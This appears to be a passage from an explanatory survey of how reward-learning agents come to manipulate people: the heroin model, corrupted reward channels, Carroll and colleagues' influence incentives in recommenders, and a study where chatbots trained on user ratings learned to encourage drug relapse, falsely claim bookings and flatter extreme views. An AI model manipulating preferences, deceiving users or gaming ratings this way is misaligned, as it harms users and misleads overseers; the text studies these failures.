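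The commenter then looked for a version of the case that would have a definite answer. Suppose an event such as a bell ringing always happens when the AI gives heroin, and the human can also influence the bell. A rational human whose utility is higher when the bell rings will try to ring it, and one whose utility is 1000 lower will try to silence it, so the AI can compare the two situations by observing the human's efforts. If the human does neither, the AI should infer that the situations are about equally good, and it then has no reason to force heroin on the human.

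This is a reasonable way to settle the scale, but it requires that the human can do something to affect the AI's choice. Armstrong's human can't, because they can only seek or avoid heroin after the AI has acted. A real person who could lock the AI out of the house would probably do so, and even an AI that assumes people are rational would have to count that as evidence against forcing heroin on them.

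Armstrong replied that, once the scale is set, the AI does choose the branch of the compound utility that is easiest to satisfy. He left open whether the procedure that sets the scale between separate utilities could also set it between the branches of a compound one. His scale came from an earlier version of the model, in which the AI estimated the size of a reward from how the human behaved afterwards and took desperate seeking as a sign of a large reward.

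The commenter asked why desperately seeking heroin should be evidence that life with it is good, when it could equally be evidence that life without it has become terrible. Armstrong conceded that this was a good point. Without the assumption that desperate seeking shows life with heroin is good, the model gives no reason to choose 2 over −998.

### Reward-seeking or easy preferences?

The commenter also objected to the phrase "easier to satisfy". Armstrong thought it was apt because the AI replaces difficult preferences about things like art and meaning with a single desire for heroin. The commenter answered that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the AI can provide, which would make their preferences harder to satisfy than before. The AI might well give them heroin anyway, because they would still seek reward strongly and often get it. The commenter therefore preferred to say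 that the AI manipulates the human into reward-seeking behaviour.

The model's numbers support the commenter. If the human had strongly avoided heroin when left alone, the surviving utility would have been U(++,−−), which is worth 2 either way, so the AI would have been indifferent. The AI compares how strongly the human acts in the two situations, and the amount of heroin it can supply doesn't affect the calculation. A naive wireheader would gain nothing from creating an addict it couldn't keep supplied, and would induce the wish about light instead.

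Armstrong answered that heroin was only the first step, and that the AI's ultimate goal would be to wirehead the human. In his example, an addict gets heroin for confirming whatever reward function the AI names. The addict could confirm the wish about the speed of light without caring about it, and only the AI would believe that they cared.

The commenter expected the problem of the missing 1000 to defeat a precise version of this argument too, and that seems right. The AI can foresee that the addict will say yes to any r it names. It can therefore take the answers at face value only if it believes that the human's true reward depends on which r it asks about. This is a compound utility again, and the human's answers don't determine how its branches are scaled relative to each other. The exchange ended without a precise version of the argument.

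### A withdrawal drug and a second sock

Other readers doubted that the human in the model was irrational. One imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own severe withdrawal symptoms. Taking it once brings no benefit, but anyone who has had a dose is better off taking more. A perfectly rational person would avoid this drug beforehand and seek it desperately afterwards, just like Armstrong's human. Here μ is correct, but the AI still does harm if it treats desperate seeking as a sign of large reward. The drug is a realistic version of the commenter's subtraction, because it makes every outcome after the first dose worse.

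Another reader replaced the heroin with a sock. The AI gives the human one sock, and the human then looks for another. The formal structure can be the same as before, but here the compound utility is the right description, because people do want a second sock once they have one, and nobody would call the gift manipulation.

One objection was that the conclusion is trivial and has nothing to do with rationality, because heroin might as well replace the human with a different entity, such as a rock, whose utility function is easier to satisfy. The reply was that this feels true, but "heroin replaces the human's utility" and "humans have a composite utility where heroin is concerned" lead to identical predictions. Observation can't decide between them, so the AI needs some prior view about what is irrational.

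### Any behaviour fits any reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this reply into a theorem. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a "planner" that turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π and has to split it into a planner and a reward function. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so it would learn nothing more by watching.

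Their first result is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner p produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. The owner who left the pan in the sink overnight might like grease or have been tired, but they might also want nothing at all and leave pans in sinks purely out of habit.

Most of these explanations are silly, and the usual way to get rid of silly explanations is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question. They then show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit any policy:

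- The person's reward is always 0, and their planner produces π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and their planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and their planner always takes the smallest immediate reward.

A very short program can build each of these three pairs from π. Any pair that fits must also contain enough information to produce π, so no pair can be much simpler than these three. Every pair of planner p and reward R also has a mirror image that is about as complex, in which the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants a clean kitchen and is fairly good at getting one from a person who wants a filthy kitchen and is systematically terrible at getting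 one.

A sensible pair, by contrast, has to include a lot of detail about human bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner has to get such facts exactly right. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, which people judge differently depending on their culture, the individual and even the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the case as a conjecture, supported by mostly qualitative arguments. The results about simplicity hold only for reasonable programming languages, since anyone could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single symbol.

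An agent can't solve the problem by hedging either. Whatever it does, there is some possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it could. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward learning needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which can't be learned from observation. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

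Examining how a person reasons might help an observer infer what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, her opponent, and want to lose to him, which she expects to do because his confidence suggests that he has an even better hand. She calls in both cases, but one algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. This difference only helps an observer who already knows what the parts of the algorithm refer to, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

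### Overriding a person's reward

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use the same framework to model an agent that overrides a person's preferences. They mention advertising as a mild example. A system shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy what is advertised and naively concludes that they really like the products.

Formally, they make two copies of every state. In the first copy, the person behaves as usual. In the second, the agent has rewritten the person's behaviour, so that the person now perfectly pursues some reward function Rᵃ that the agent chose. At the start, the agent decides which copy the person will live in. Three descriptions of the person fit everything they do:

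- The person is rational throughout, and their real reward is a "twisted" one that matches the original in the first copy and Rᵃ in the second.
- The person's real reward is the twisted one, and the agent has overridden their rationality in the second copy, but by coincidence in exactly the way that serves the twisted reward.
- The person's real reward is the original one in both copies, and in the second copy the agent has forced them to act against it.

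The heroin model's AI accepts the first description, and Armstrong's μ′ corresponds to the third. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an agent overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour scores poorly on that function. Applying this definition still requires the right pair of planner and reward function, because a forced dose wouldn't count as overriding if the twisted reward were the real one. The definition also has no natural zero point, so an agent that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their reward function.

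An agent may have reason to override even if it thinks the twisted reward, Rᵃ, is very unlikely. Suppose it gives Rᵃ a probability of 1%. If the agent leaves the kitchen's owner alone, they achieve 0.6 by their original reward, the most the old oven allows. The agent could instead give the owner a passion for humming while they clean. Humming is easy, so Rᵃ reaches 1. The kitchen stays as clean as before, so the original reward stays at 0.6. The expected value is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.604, slightly better than leaving the owner alone. An obsession that ruined the owner's life would fail this test because it would lower the original reward, which has 99% of the weight.

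The agent has more reason to change the owner if the owner isn't fully rational. If procrastination means that the owner gets a reward of only 0.5, the agent gains by turning them into someone who perfectly pursues their own original reward. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination that would count against this.

### How wrong can the model of behaviour be?

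If a reward learner has to assume something about people, it matters how wrong the assumption can be before the learned reward becomes useless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the standard assumptions. The assumption that people act optimally, which is essentially Armstrong's μ, isn't robust to any error. The "Boltzmann-rational" assumption, that people choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes slip, is robust to many kinds of error if the learned reward only has to identify the best policies correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a stricter standard, which requires the learned reward to rank all policies correctly. By that standard, the Boltzmann-rational assumption is robust only to errors about how often people slip.

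Allowing for slips wouldn't help much with heroin. Random mistakes go in all directions, whereas an addict's behaviour consistently points towards the drug.

The agent could also run tests instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among several options while learning how often each one pays off. An observer sees the user's choices but not the results, and tries to work out whether the user perceives the results accurately. In the simplest kind of bias, the user mistakes a fixed share of failures for successes. If an option pays off 40% of the time and the user sees half of its failures as successes, it seems to pay off 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really pays off 70% of the time makes the same choices with the same probabilities, so the observer can't tell the two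 users apart however long it watches.

The more strongly a user with confirmation bias expects success, the more they discount a failure. To test for this bias, the observer can make the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it, so a single choice after the failures is enough to tell the two apart with a small chance of error. The same test can fail for the simpler bias. Whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias is an open question.

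The test doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer chooses between only two precisely described kinds of user, which is already a strong assumption about how people work. In the heroin case, the nearest equivalent would be to give the human a dose and see what happens. That would harm the human, and the AI would learn nothing it couldn't already predict.

Some researchers think this is a reason to stop treating preferences as the basic unit of value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises preference-based models partly because they treat addictions as authentic preferences. Any fix has to bring in an outside concept, such as human flourishing, and even then it can exclude only the obviously distorted preferences. The heroin model is consistent with this criticism, since the AI goes wrong despite having a complete and accurate record of what the human would do.

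### When only the agent is mistaken

A wrong reading can also mislead an agent without changing the person. *CIRL Wireheading* (Tom Everitt, posting as tom4everitt, 2017) gives a two-state counterexample to the argument that assistance-game agents should be immune to wireheading because they use their observations only as evidence about the reward and don't try to maximise them.

For example, the kitchen robot can go to the kitchen, go to the pantry, or wait and let its owner's gesture decide. The owner wants it in the kitchen. The light in the pantry distorts the robot's camera image, so when the owner waves it back to the kitchen, it sees a signal to stay. The camera works properly in the kitchen, but the owner's two gestures have the same effect there, so the robot can't learn from them which room the owner prefers. The robot doesn't know that its view in the pantry is unreliable. After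 waiting for gestures for some time, it concludes that the owner most likely prefers it in the pantry, and from then on it goes straight there and stays.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues treat the problem more generally in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function determines how they differ. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They prove that even an agent that aims for the true reward, and treats the observed one purely as evidence, can do almost as badly as possible. This holds even if the environment has no traps and the agent knows a limit on how many states are corrupt. If the largest possible reward is 1 and there are n states, the agent's worst-case average loss per step approaches 1 − 1/n (0.9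 with ten states).

The agent does so badly because it can learn a state's reward only by being there, so it never gets evidence against a corrupt state that appears excellent. Learning from a person's choices usually helps, since a choice made in one state gives information about others. In Everitt's example it doesn't, because he set it up so that nothing the owner does in the kitchen gives information about the pantry. He considers having the agent trust an estimate only when several sources support it, and thinks this may help somewhat, but the agent would still be misled if a group of corrupt states supported the same false estimate.

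A commenter suggested that the problem arose because the agent could do something the supervisor couldn't, which was move to the second state. Everitt answered that the agent could also get there by chance. It only needs to be able to stay there.

Armstrong found it a bit annoying that the example relied on an incorrect observation. An agent will learn the right values if it observes the human correctly and the human acts perfectly on their preferences, so at least one of those conditions has to fail for the agent to go wrong. He would have dropped the second, as in the heroin model. Everitt replied that incorrect observations are plausible, because people can construct images that fool neural networks, and that a human who acts irrationally because of drugs or propaganda could be modelled in much the same way. But he was interested in the agent wireheading itself, in some sense, rather than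 the human.

The two mistakes need different fixes. A better camera would get the kitchen robot out of the pantry, because the owner still wants what they always wanted and still signals it. It wouldn't help the AI in the heroin model, which already observed everything correctly.

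## How gradual preference shaping works

An agent can correctly observe a person's preferences, correctly predict how they will change, and still have a reason to change them. Suppose the kitchen robot's score each week is how satisfied the owner is that week. If the robot leaves the kitchen slightly greasier than the owner likes, the owner grumbles, which lowers its score by, say, 2 points that week. The owner then gets used to the grease, and because their standard is now a little easier to meet, the robot scores 0.1 points more in every later week.

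If the robot plans over a year, lowering the standard by one notch in the first week loses 2 points and gains 51 × 0.1 = 5.1. Lowering it by another notch each week remains worthwhile through week 31, when the gain is 2.1. By then the owner accepts a kitchen that would have appalled them at the start of the year, although no single week brought a large change. The owner still wants a clean kitchen, but their standard of clean is laxer, and the robot still has to clean it. This is gradual preference shaping, a change in what a person wants that builds up over many interactions because the agent's later reward depends on what the person wants.

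### A person whose reward function changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a single reward function that never changes.

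Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in θ, leads to state s′ and leaves the person in θ′. So the same rule describes how the agent changes the world and how it changes the person.

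The reward functions can score the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthy and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The model doesn't determine whether Alice's earlier or later reward function should score the assistant, so the designer has to choose.

One obvious choice is to score each step by the person's reward function at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

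U_RT = the sum, over steps t from 0 to H − 1, of R_θ(t)(s(t), a(t), s(t+1))

Here θ(t) is the person's cognitive state at step t and H is the optimisation horizon. The objective seems reasonable because the agent's goal is to make the person as happy as possible at each moment, by their own judgement at that moment.

The real-time reward objective is also close to what some existing systems optimise. Recommender systems choose which videos, articles or posts a user sees, and some companies train them by reinforcement learning, with engagement such as clicks as the reward. Users click according to what they want at the time, so total clicks over many steps roughly correspond to total real-time reward. The match is loose, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on simplifying assumptions.

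Such a system doesn't need an explicit theory of its users' minds. Users are part of its environment, and its recommendations can change them, so learning to collect clicks over a long period includes learning which recommendations turn users into people who click more. Turner's objection applies less to gradual shaping than to naive wireheading, because training can reinforce whatever came before a rise in clicks.

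### The conspiracy example

The paper's main example is a man called Bob, who is in one of two cognitive states, "natural" or "influenced". At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them puts him in the influenced state for the next step, making him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but in his influenced state he wants it always to show them, even if he stops being one.

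Natural Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and influenced Bob values it at +100. Natural Bob values inaction at 10, and influenced Bob values it at −100. The values for inaction come from an appendix, where Carroll and colleagues give them for an example they call mathematically identical. The table compares the total real-time reward of two policies, starting from natural Bob.

| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
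|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The AI is penalized once, when natural Bob objects, and rewarded at every later step, when influenced Bob approves. Over H steps, influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1) and inaction earns 10H, so influence earns more when H is greater than about 2.2, meaning three steps or more. This agrees with the main text of the paper. According to one table in its appendix, the AI influences Bob as soon as it plans more than one step ahead, but with these numbers influence would earn 0 over two steps and inaction would earn 20.

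The same calculation works for other numbers. If influence costs c at the first step and earns g at each later one, and leaving the person alone earns b per step, influence is better when

H > (c + g) / (g − b)

provided that g is larger than b. Suppose natural Bob objected ten times as strongly, so that c is 1,000. The AI would then need 13 steps instead of three. Or suppose influenced Bob were only slightly easier to please than natural Bob, with g at 11 and b still at 10. The AI would need 112 steps, which is less than six days for an app that Bob opens 20 times a day.

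One defence of the real-time objective is that if influenced Bob really values the material at 100 per step, converting him may be right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this relies on two disputed assumptions: that a person's rewards at different times can be added up, and that the numbers of two different selves are on a common scale. Another defence is that natural Bob should object more strongly the longer the conversion would last, which would cancel the AI's gain. But if natural Bob may raise his numbers to get his way, influenced Bob may raise his in reply, and so on without end.

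### What counts as influence

Bob's preferences might change without any AI, as everyone's do, so Carroll and colleagues need a baseline. They use an "inaction policy" under which the agent does nothing at every step. The natural evolution of a person's reward function is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states that this policy would produce. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it does so:

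P(θ(0), …, θ(H − 1) | π*) ≠ P(θ(0), …, θ(H − 1) | π_noop) for every optimal policy π*

where π_noop is the inaction policy. If even one optimal policy leaves the natural evolution alone, there is no influence incentive in this sense, though an agent might still happen to pick a different optimal policy.

The definition depends on an agent's effects, not its aims. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions change what a person wants, every optimal policy changes their preferences, so the objective creates an influence incentive even though it has nothing to do with the person. By the same definition, the AI in *Heroin model* has an influence incentive, provided the analyst models the drug's effects correctly.

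Other researchers use narrower definitions, under which an agent has an incentive to change a person only if doing so is a means to its reward. They generally assume accidental changes are less harmful than ones the agent has reason to produce. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, partly because the assumption failed in a simulated recommender that Farquhar and others built in 2022 to study the question.

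The baseline is a weak point of the definition because it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show that by default, but they admit this is somewhat arbitrary.

### When long planning guarantees influence

Bob's case depends on particular numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result, Theorem 1. It covers finite DR-MDPs with deterministic outcomes and two cognitive states, an original θ₀ and an influenced θ₁. The agent can move the person to θ₁ only by taking a particular action in a reachable state, and no action moves them back.

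The theorem compares long-run averages. For a policy π that starts in state s with the person in θ, let

r̄(π, s, θ) = the limit, as h grows, of (1/h) · (the total real-time reward over the first h steps)

Let s₁ be the state just after the influence. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − (the largest r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) over all policies π′ that never influence) > ε

for a positive number ε. In words, the agent can earn more per step, on average, with the changed person than it ever could with the original one. If so, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

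The proof uses the same arithmetic as the conspiracy example. The agent needs a fixed number of steps to reach the state where it can influence the person, and it loses a fixed amount on the way. After that, it gains more than ε per step over any policy that leaves the person alone, so over enough steps the gain exceeds the loss. A finite model has only finitely many fixed policies, so one horizon is long enough for the agent to do better than all those that leave the person alone. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the AI stops, but the calculation for him is almost the same.

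The condition is met if the agent can get even a slightly higher average score from the person after their preference changes. The new preference needn't be trivial, easy or even pleasant, and the person needn't have been hard to satisfy before. However, the theorem gives no upper limit on how long the horizon has to be, and it assumes that influence is permanent and that the agent finds the best policy, which a real agent might never do.

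### Why a shorter horizon isn't always safer

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether shortening an agent's horizon prevents influence. Some recommended short horizons, while others gave examples in which a horizon of a single step led to influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects, any of which can apply to a given kind of influence.

The horizon limits what the agent can do within an episode. Some kinds of influence take many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult concept or wearing down a settled conviction. If one of these takes at least 20 steps, an agent trained on ten-step episodes can't complete it during training, so training can't reinforce it.

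The number of steps available also affects whether influence is worthwhile. For example, the AI gains by converting Bob only if it has at least three steps.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because an agent with a short horizon can overlook the later losses its influence causes. The paper's example is clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today, but users who fall for it lose trust in the recommendations and engage less later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives the agent a reward of 5 for an ordinary article and 8 for clickbait, and a disillusioned user gives 1 for everything from then on. An agent that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait for 8. Over ten steps it earns 8 + 9 × 1 = 17, whereas ordinary articles would have earned 50. An agent that plans two steps ahead compares 8 + 1 = 9 with at least 5 + 5 = 10, and starts with an ordinary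 article.

If the agent knows that the interaction ends after ten steps, its best plan is to show nine ordinary articles and then clickbait, because the disappointment comes only after the interaction ends. An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and replans after each step never reaches the last step of its plan, so it keeps showing ordinary articles. If this replanning agent looks only one or two steps ahead, it leaves natural Bob as he is. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the agent keeps him that way, since this earns an immediate reward of 100 and stopping brings a penalty of 100.

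YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommender partly to reduce clickbait, according to a 2019 talk that Carroll and colleagues cite. They say this worked, but warn that a longer horizon may let a system discover how to make users addicted, which a system with a short horizon couldn't do.

Even for a single kind of influence, there may be no simple threshold horizon above which influencing the person is the better choice. One constructed example in the appendix resembles a craze that wears off. Leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them loses 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step and eventually becoming a loss. Influence is better for horizons of six to 15 steps and worse for all others. Over six steps it earns 10, compared with 6 for leaving the person alone, and over 16 steps it earns 15, compared with 16. Carroll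 and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is better at every odd horizon and at no even one, though they don't expect to meet such cases in practice.

### Systems that plan further ahead than they seem to

A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. Krueger and others argued in 2020 that a short horizon may keep an agent from learning that influence is valuable, but that details of the training set-up can accidentally let it learn this anyway. Carroll and colleagues describe one way this could happen in ordinary recommender systems.

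In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by how much it predicted the video would add to the user's watch time for the whole session. That total depends on what the system recommends later. Companies regularly retrain such systems on data from their latest version. Each retraining measures how well the current policy does in the long run, and the next version picks the items that did best. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this loop policy iteration. With accurate predictions, it converges on the best long-horizon policy, even though the system picks one item at a time and makes no plans.

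In Bob's example, suppose the system scores each item by the total reward over ten steps, including the current one. At first it never shows anyone conspiracy theories, apart from a few random trials. In its records, showing one to natural Bob earns −100, then −100 again when the system goes back to doing nothing, then 10 for each of the remaining eight steps, a total of −120. Leaving him alone earns 100. But some users arrive already influenced, and for them one more conspiracy theory earns 100 − 100 + 80 = 80, whereas doing nothing earns −100 + 90 = −10. After the first retraining, the system therefore leaves natural users alone and shows influenced users more conspiracy theories.

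This changes the records for natural Bob. A random trial on him now leads to −100 followed by nine steps at 100, because the new version keeps feeding him once he is influenced. The total is 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. After the second retraining, the system converts him, though all it has ever done is pick the next item with the highest predicted total.

Real recommenders differ from this in that their predictions are imperfect, their users and content keep changing, and companies filter and reorder the results, for example to make them more varied. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied how much these factors reduce a system's ability to influence people.

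### Which way the preferences move

The agent moves preferences in whatever direction raises later reward, which need not be towards something trivial. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the cooperative video game Overcooked, in which a robot and a human make soup together. Each dish needs three onion deliveries and one plate delivery, and is worth 25 points. The human also gets some enjoyment from the work, which depends on a number θ between 0 and 1. Delivering an onion adds θ to their reward, and delivering a plate adds 1 − θ.

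People in this model come to like what they do. After each onion, θ moves halfway to 1, and after each plate it moves halfway to 0. A human who starts at 0 enjoys only plates, but after delivering three onions they are at 0.875. Since a dish needs three onions and only one plate, a complete onion-lover can get up to 2 points more per dish than a complete plate-lover. The robot therefore has a reason to stand in front of the plates until the human gives up and starts on the onions. If the team loses one dish this way, which is worth 26 to the plate-lover, the robot needs roughly 13 later dishes to make up for it.

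The robot creates an ordinary preference, for a task that takes more work than the one the human preferred before. A naive wireheader would skip the onions and make the human want something that requires no cooking. The robot in the example can't do that because the model allows preferences to change only through practice.

In other cases an AI with the real-time objective has no reason to influence people. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and thinks he should drink two. The AI could make him anxious about dehydration so that he aimed for three or four, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. He would drink more but be just as disappointed, and he would worry more, so the AI leaves him alone. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. The AI could persuade him to become one, but it doesn't, because it would then have to serve an unhappy poet.

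The direction also depends on how the person's ratings are scaled, as it did in naive wireheading. In another example from the appendix, the original person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the influenced person gives 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone, yet an AI with the real-time objective influences them at every step except the last. Over ten steps, this gives a total rating of 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, compared with 50 for leaving them alone. If we subtract 20 from both of the influenced person's ratings, they still prefer being left alone by the same margin, but the AI no longer has a reason to influence the person.

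Shaping can also be welcome. Bob's missing numbers came from an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes when tired but appreciates once she is energised. The states, actions and rewards correspond exactly to Bob's, so any objective computed from them alone must treat the two cases alike, even though many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

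Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, suggest that the difference might lie in people's preferences about their own preferences and about how those preferences form. Diana may want to become someone who likes exercise, and may accept nudging to get there. Bob would presumably accept neither the result nor the method. The DR-MDP leaves out these preferences because each reward function scores what happens in the world and can't score a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this among its limitations.

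### Simulated users and real ones

All of these examples assume that preferences respond to what the agent does. Franklin and colleagues review psychological research that supports this in general. Behaviour often produces new preferences, and people tend to like activities they find easier. If a recommender nudges a user towards some kind of content, the user may come to like it, click on it more and so receive more of it. Franklin and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh and Evans, who study this kind of feedback as "user tampering", for the claim that it can escalate and change the user's preferences over time. They also cite a 2020 study by Alfano and others, which found that such systems will recommend extremist content to keep users engaged.

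Experiments on preference shaping have used simulated users. In 2022, Micah Carroll and co-authors simulated a recommender that learned both what its users preferred and how those preferences changed. They assumed that users were Boltzmann-rational, and so occasionally made mistakes. The system had to infer each user's preferences from that user's history. The method also relies on different users' preferences changing in similar ways, so that the system can learn from some users how others' preferences will change.

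A simulated user's preferences drift because the designer wrote a rule that makes them drift. Simulations can test whether a training procedure finds and exploits such a rule, which is a substantial part of the argument, but they can't show how easily real people's preferences move or in which direction. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether companies' reinforcement-learning recommenders learn to influence users in harmful, long-term ways. They see clickbait, and the flattery that language models learn from users' ratings, as consistent with their model, but neither requires a lasting change in what the user wants.

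Measuring such a change in real users is difficult. Methods that learn a reward function from behaviour don't separate preferences from beliefs, moods and appetites. A person who refuses a second breakfast because they are full still likes breakfast. Someone who starts clicking on conspiracy videos may want something new, or may still want the truth and now believe that the videos contain it. A study would also have to estimate what the same users would have wanted without the system, the inaction baseline, and run long enough to detect a slow drift.

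The question is becoming more pressing as developers consider systems that adapt to each user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for language models that learn continuously from a person's ratings, corrections and engagement, and follow that person's preferences as they evolve. She counts manipulation and the locking-in of a person's values among the risks, and thinks developers can manage them by limiting personalisation. In her view, the main technical difficulty is distinguishing a user's stable preferences from passing noise. Gradual shaping adds another difficulty, because a preference the model produced could also be stable, and the model would then learn it as correct.

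## When the agent changes the rating and not the preference

A kitchen robot needs weeks of grumbling to lower its owner's standard of clean, but only a minute to hide the dirty plates in a cupboard. If its reward is the rating the owner gives on coming home, hiding the plates raises the reward by changing what the owner believes. The owner still wants clean plates just as much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner rates a kitchen that looks clean 9 and a dirty one 3. Washing up succeeds with probability 0.6, so it earns 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 on average. Hiding the plates earns 9, or 0 if the owner opens the cupboard before giving the rating, which happens with probability q. Hiding therefore earns more on average when 9 × (1 − q) > 6.6, or when q is below about 0.27. If the owner gives the rating at the door and opens the cupboard the next morning, q is 0 and hiding always earns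 9.

The robot could also improve the owner's mood by praising their cooking just before asking for the rating, or ask in front of guests, when the owner would be embarrassed to say 3. None of this changes what the owner wants. If the owner learns about the cupboard, they will take the 9 back. If their standards had slipped instead, they could see the grease and not mind.

### The final-reward objective

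One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare fits this situation closely. The final-reward objective scores everything that happened by the person's judgement at the end:

U_FR = the sum, over steps t from 0 to H − 1, of R_θ(H)(s(t), a(t), s(t+1))

This objective differs from the real-time objective only in replacing θ(t) with θ(H), the person's cognitive state after the last step. This has some appeal because people often judge an experience better in retrospect. But the agent now has to please only the person who exists at the end, regardless of how they came to be that way.

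In the conspiracy example, natural Bob's objection therefore never counts. After one conspiracy theory, Bob is influenced and rates it at 100, while natural Bob would have rated doing nothing at 10. The AI converts him even with a horizon of one step, whereas under the real-time objective it needed a horizon of three.

Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback. People compare replies after reading them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they choose. People can therefore end up choosing a reply because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves something out. The match is loose, and Carroll and colleagues also list this training method under a "myopic" objective, which scores one step at a time.

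The formula doesn't show whether the agent changed a preference, because believing a lie about the plates changes the owner's cognitive state just as acquiring a taste for grease does. Telling the two apart requires looking at the owner.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Companies get thumbs-up ratings from users for free, which makes them tempting to train on. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to test what training large language models (LLMs) on such feedback could lead to. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests.

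In each round of training, the model held conversations of one or two exchanges with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations good and the lowest-rated sixteenth bad, to stand in for thumbs up and thumbs down. They then trained the model on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of replies. The updated model started the next round.

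They built four settings, with about 128,000 opening prompts between them.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs again | encourage it | the user's wish for approval |
| Booking | asks for a reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | claim that it made the booking | the user's beliefs |
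| Advice | is unsure whether to do something risky | leave out the dangers | the user's decision |
| Politics | asks a question that gives away their views | agree, however extreme the views | the user's wish for agreement |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had stayed off heroin since an overdose was nervous about a visiting critic. The trained model told him a small dose was a great idea. In an advice conversation, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip the medication that prevents organ rejection.

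The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model discovered new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. When the researchers let the trained models reason in a private scratchpad, some passages were consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the models used the scratchpad to justify whatever behaviour training had rewarded.

### Two users in a hundred

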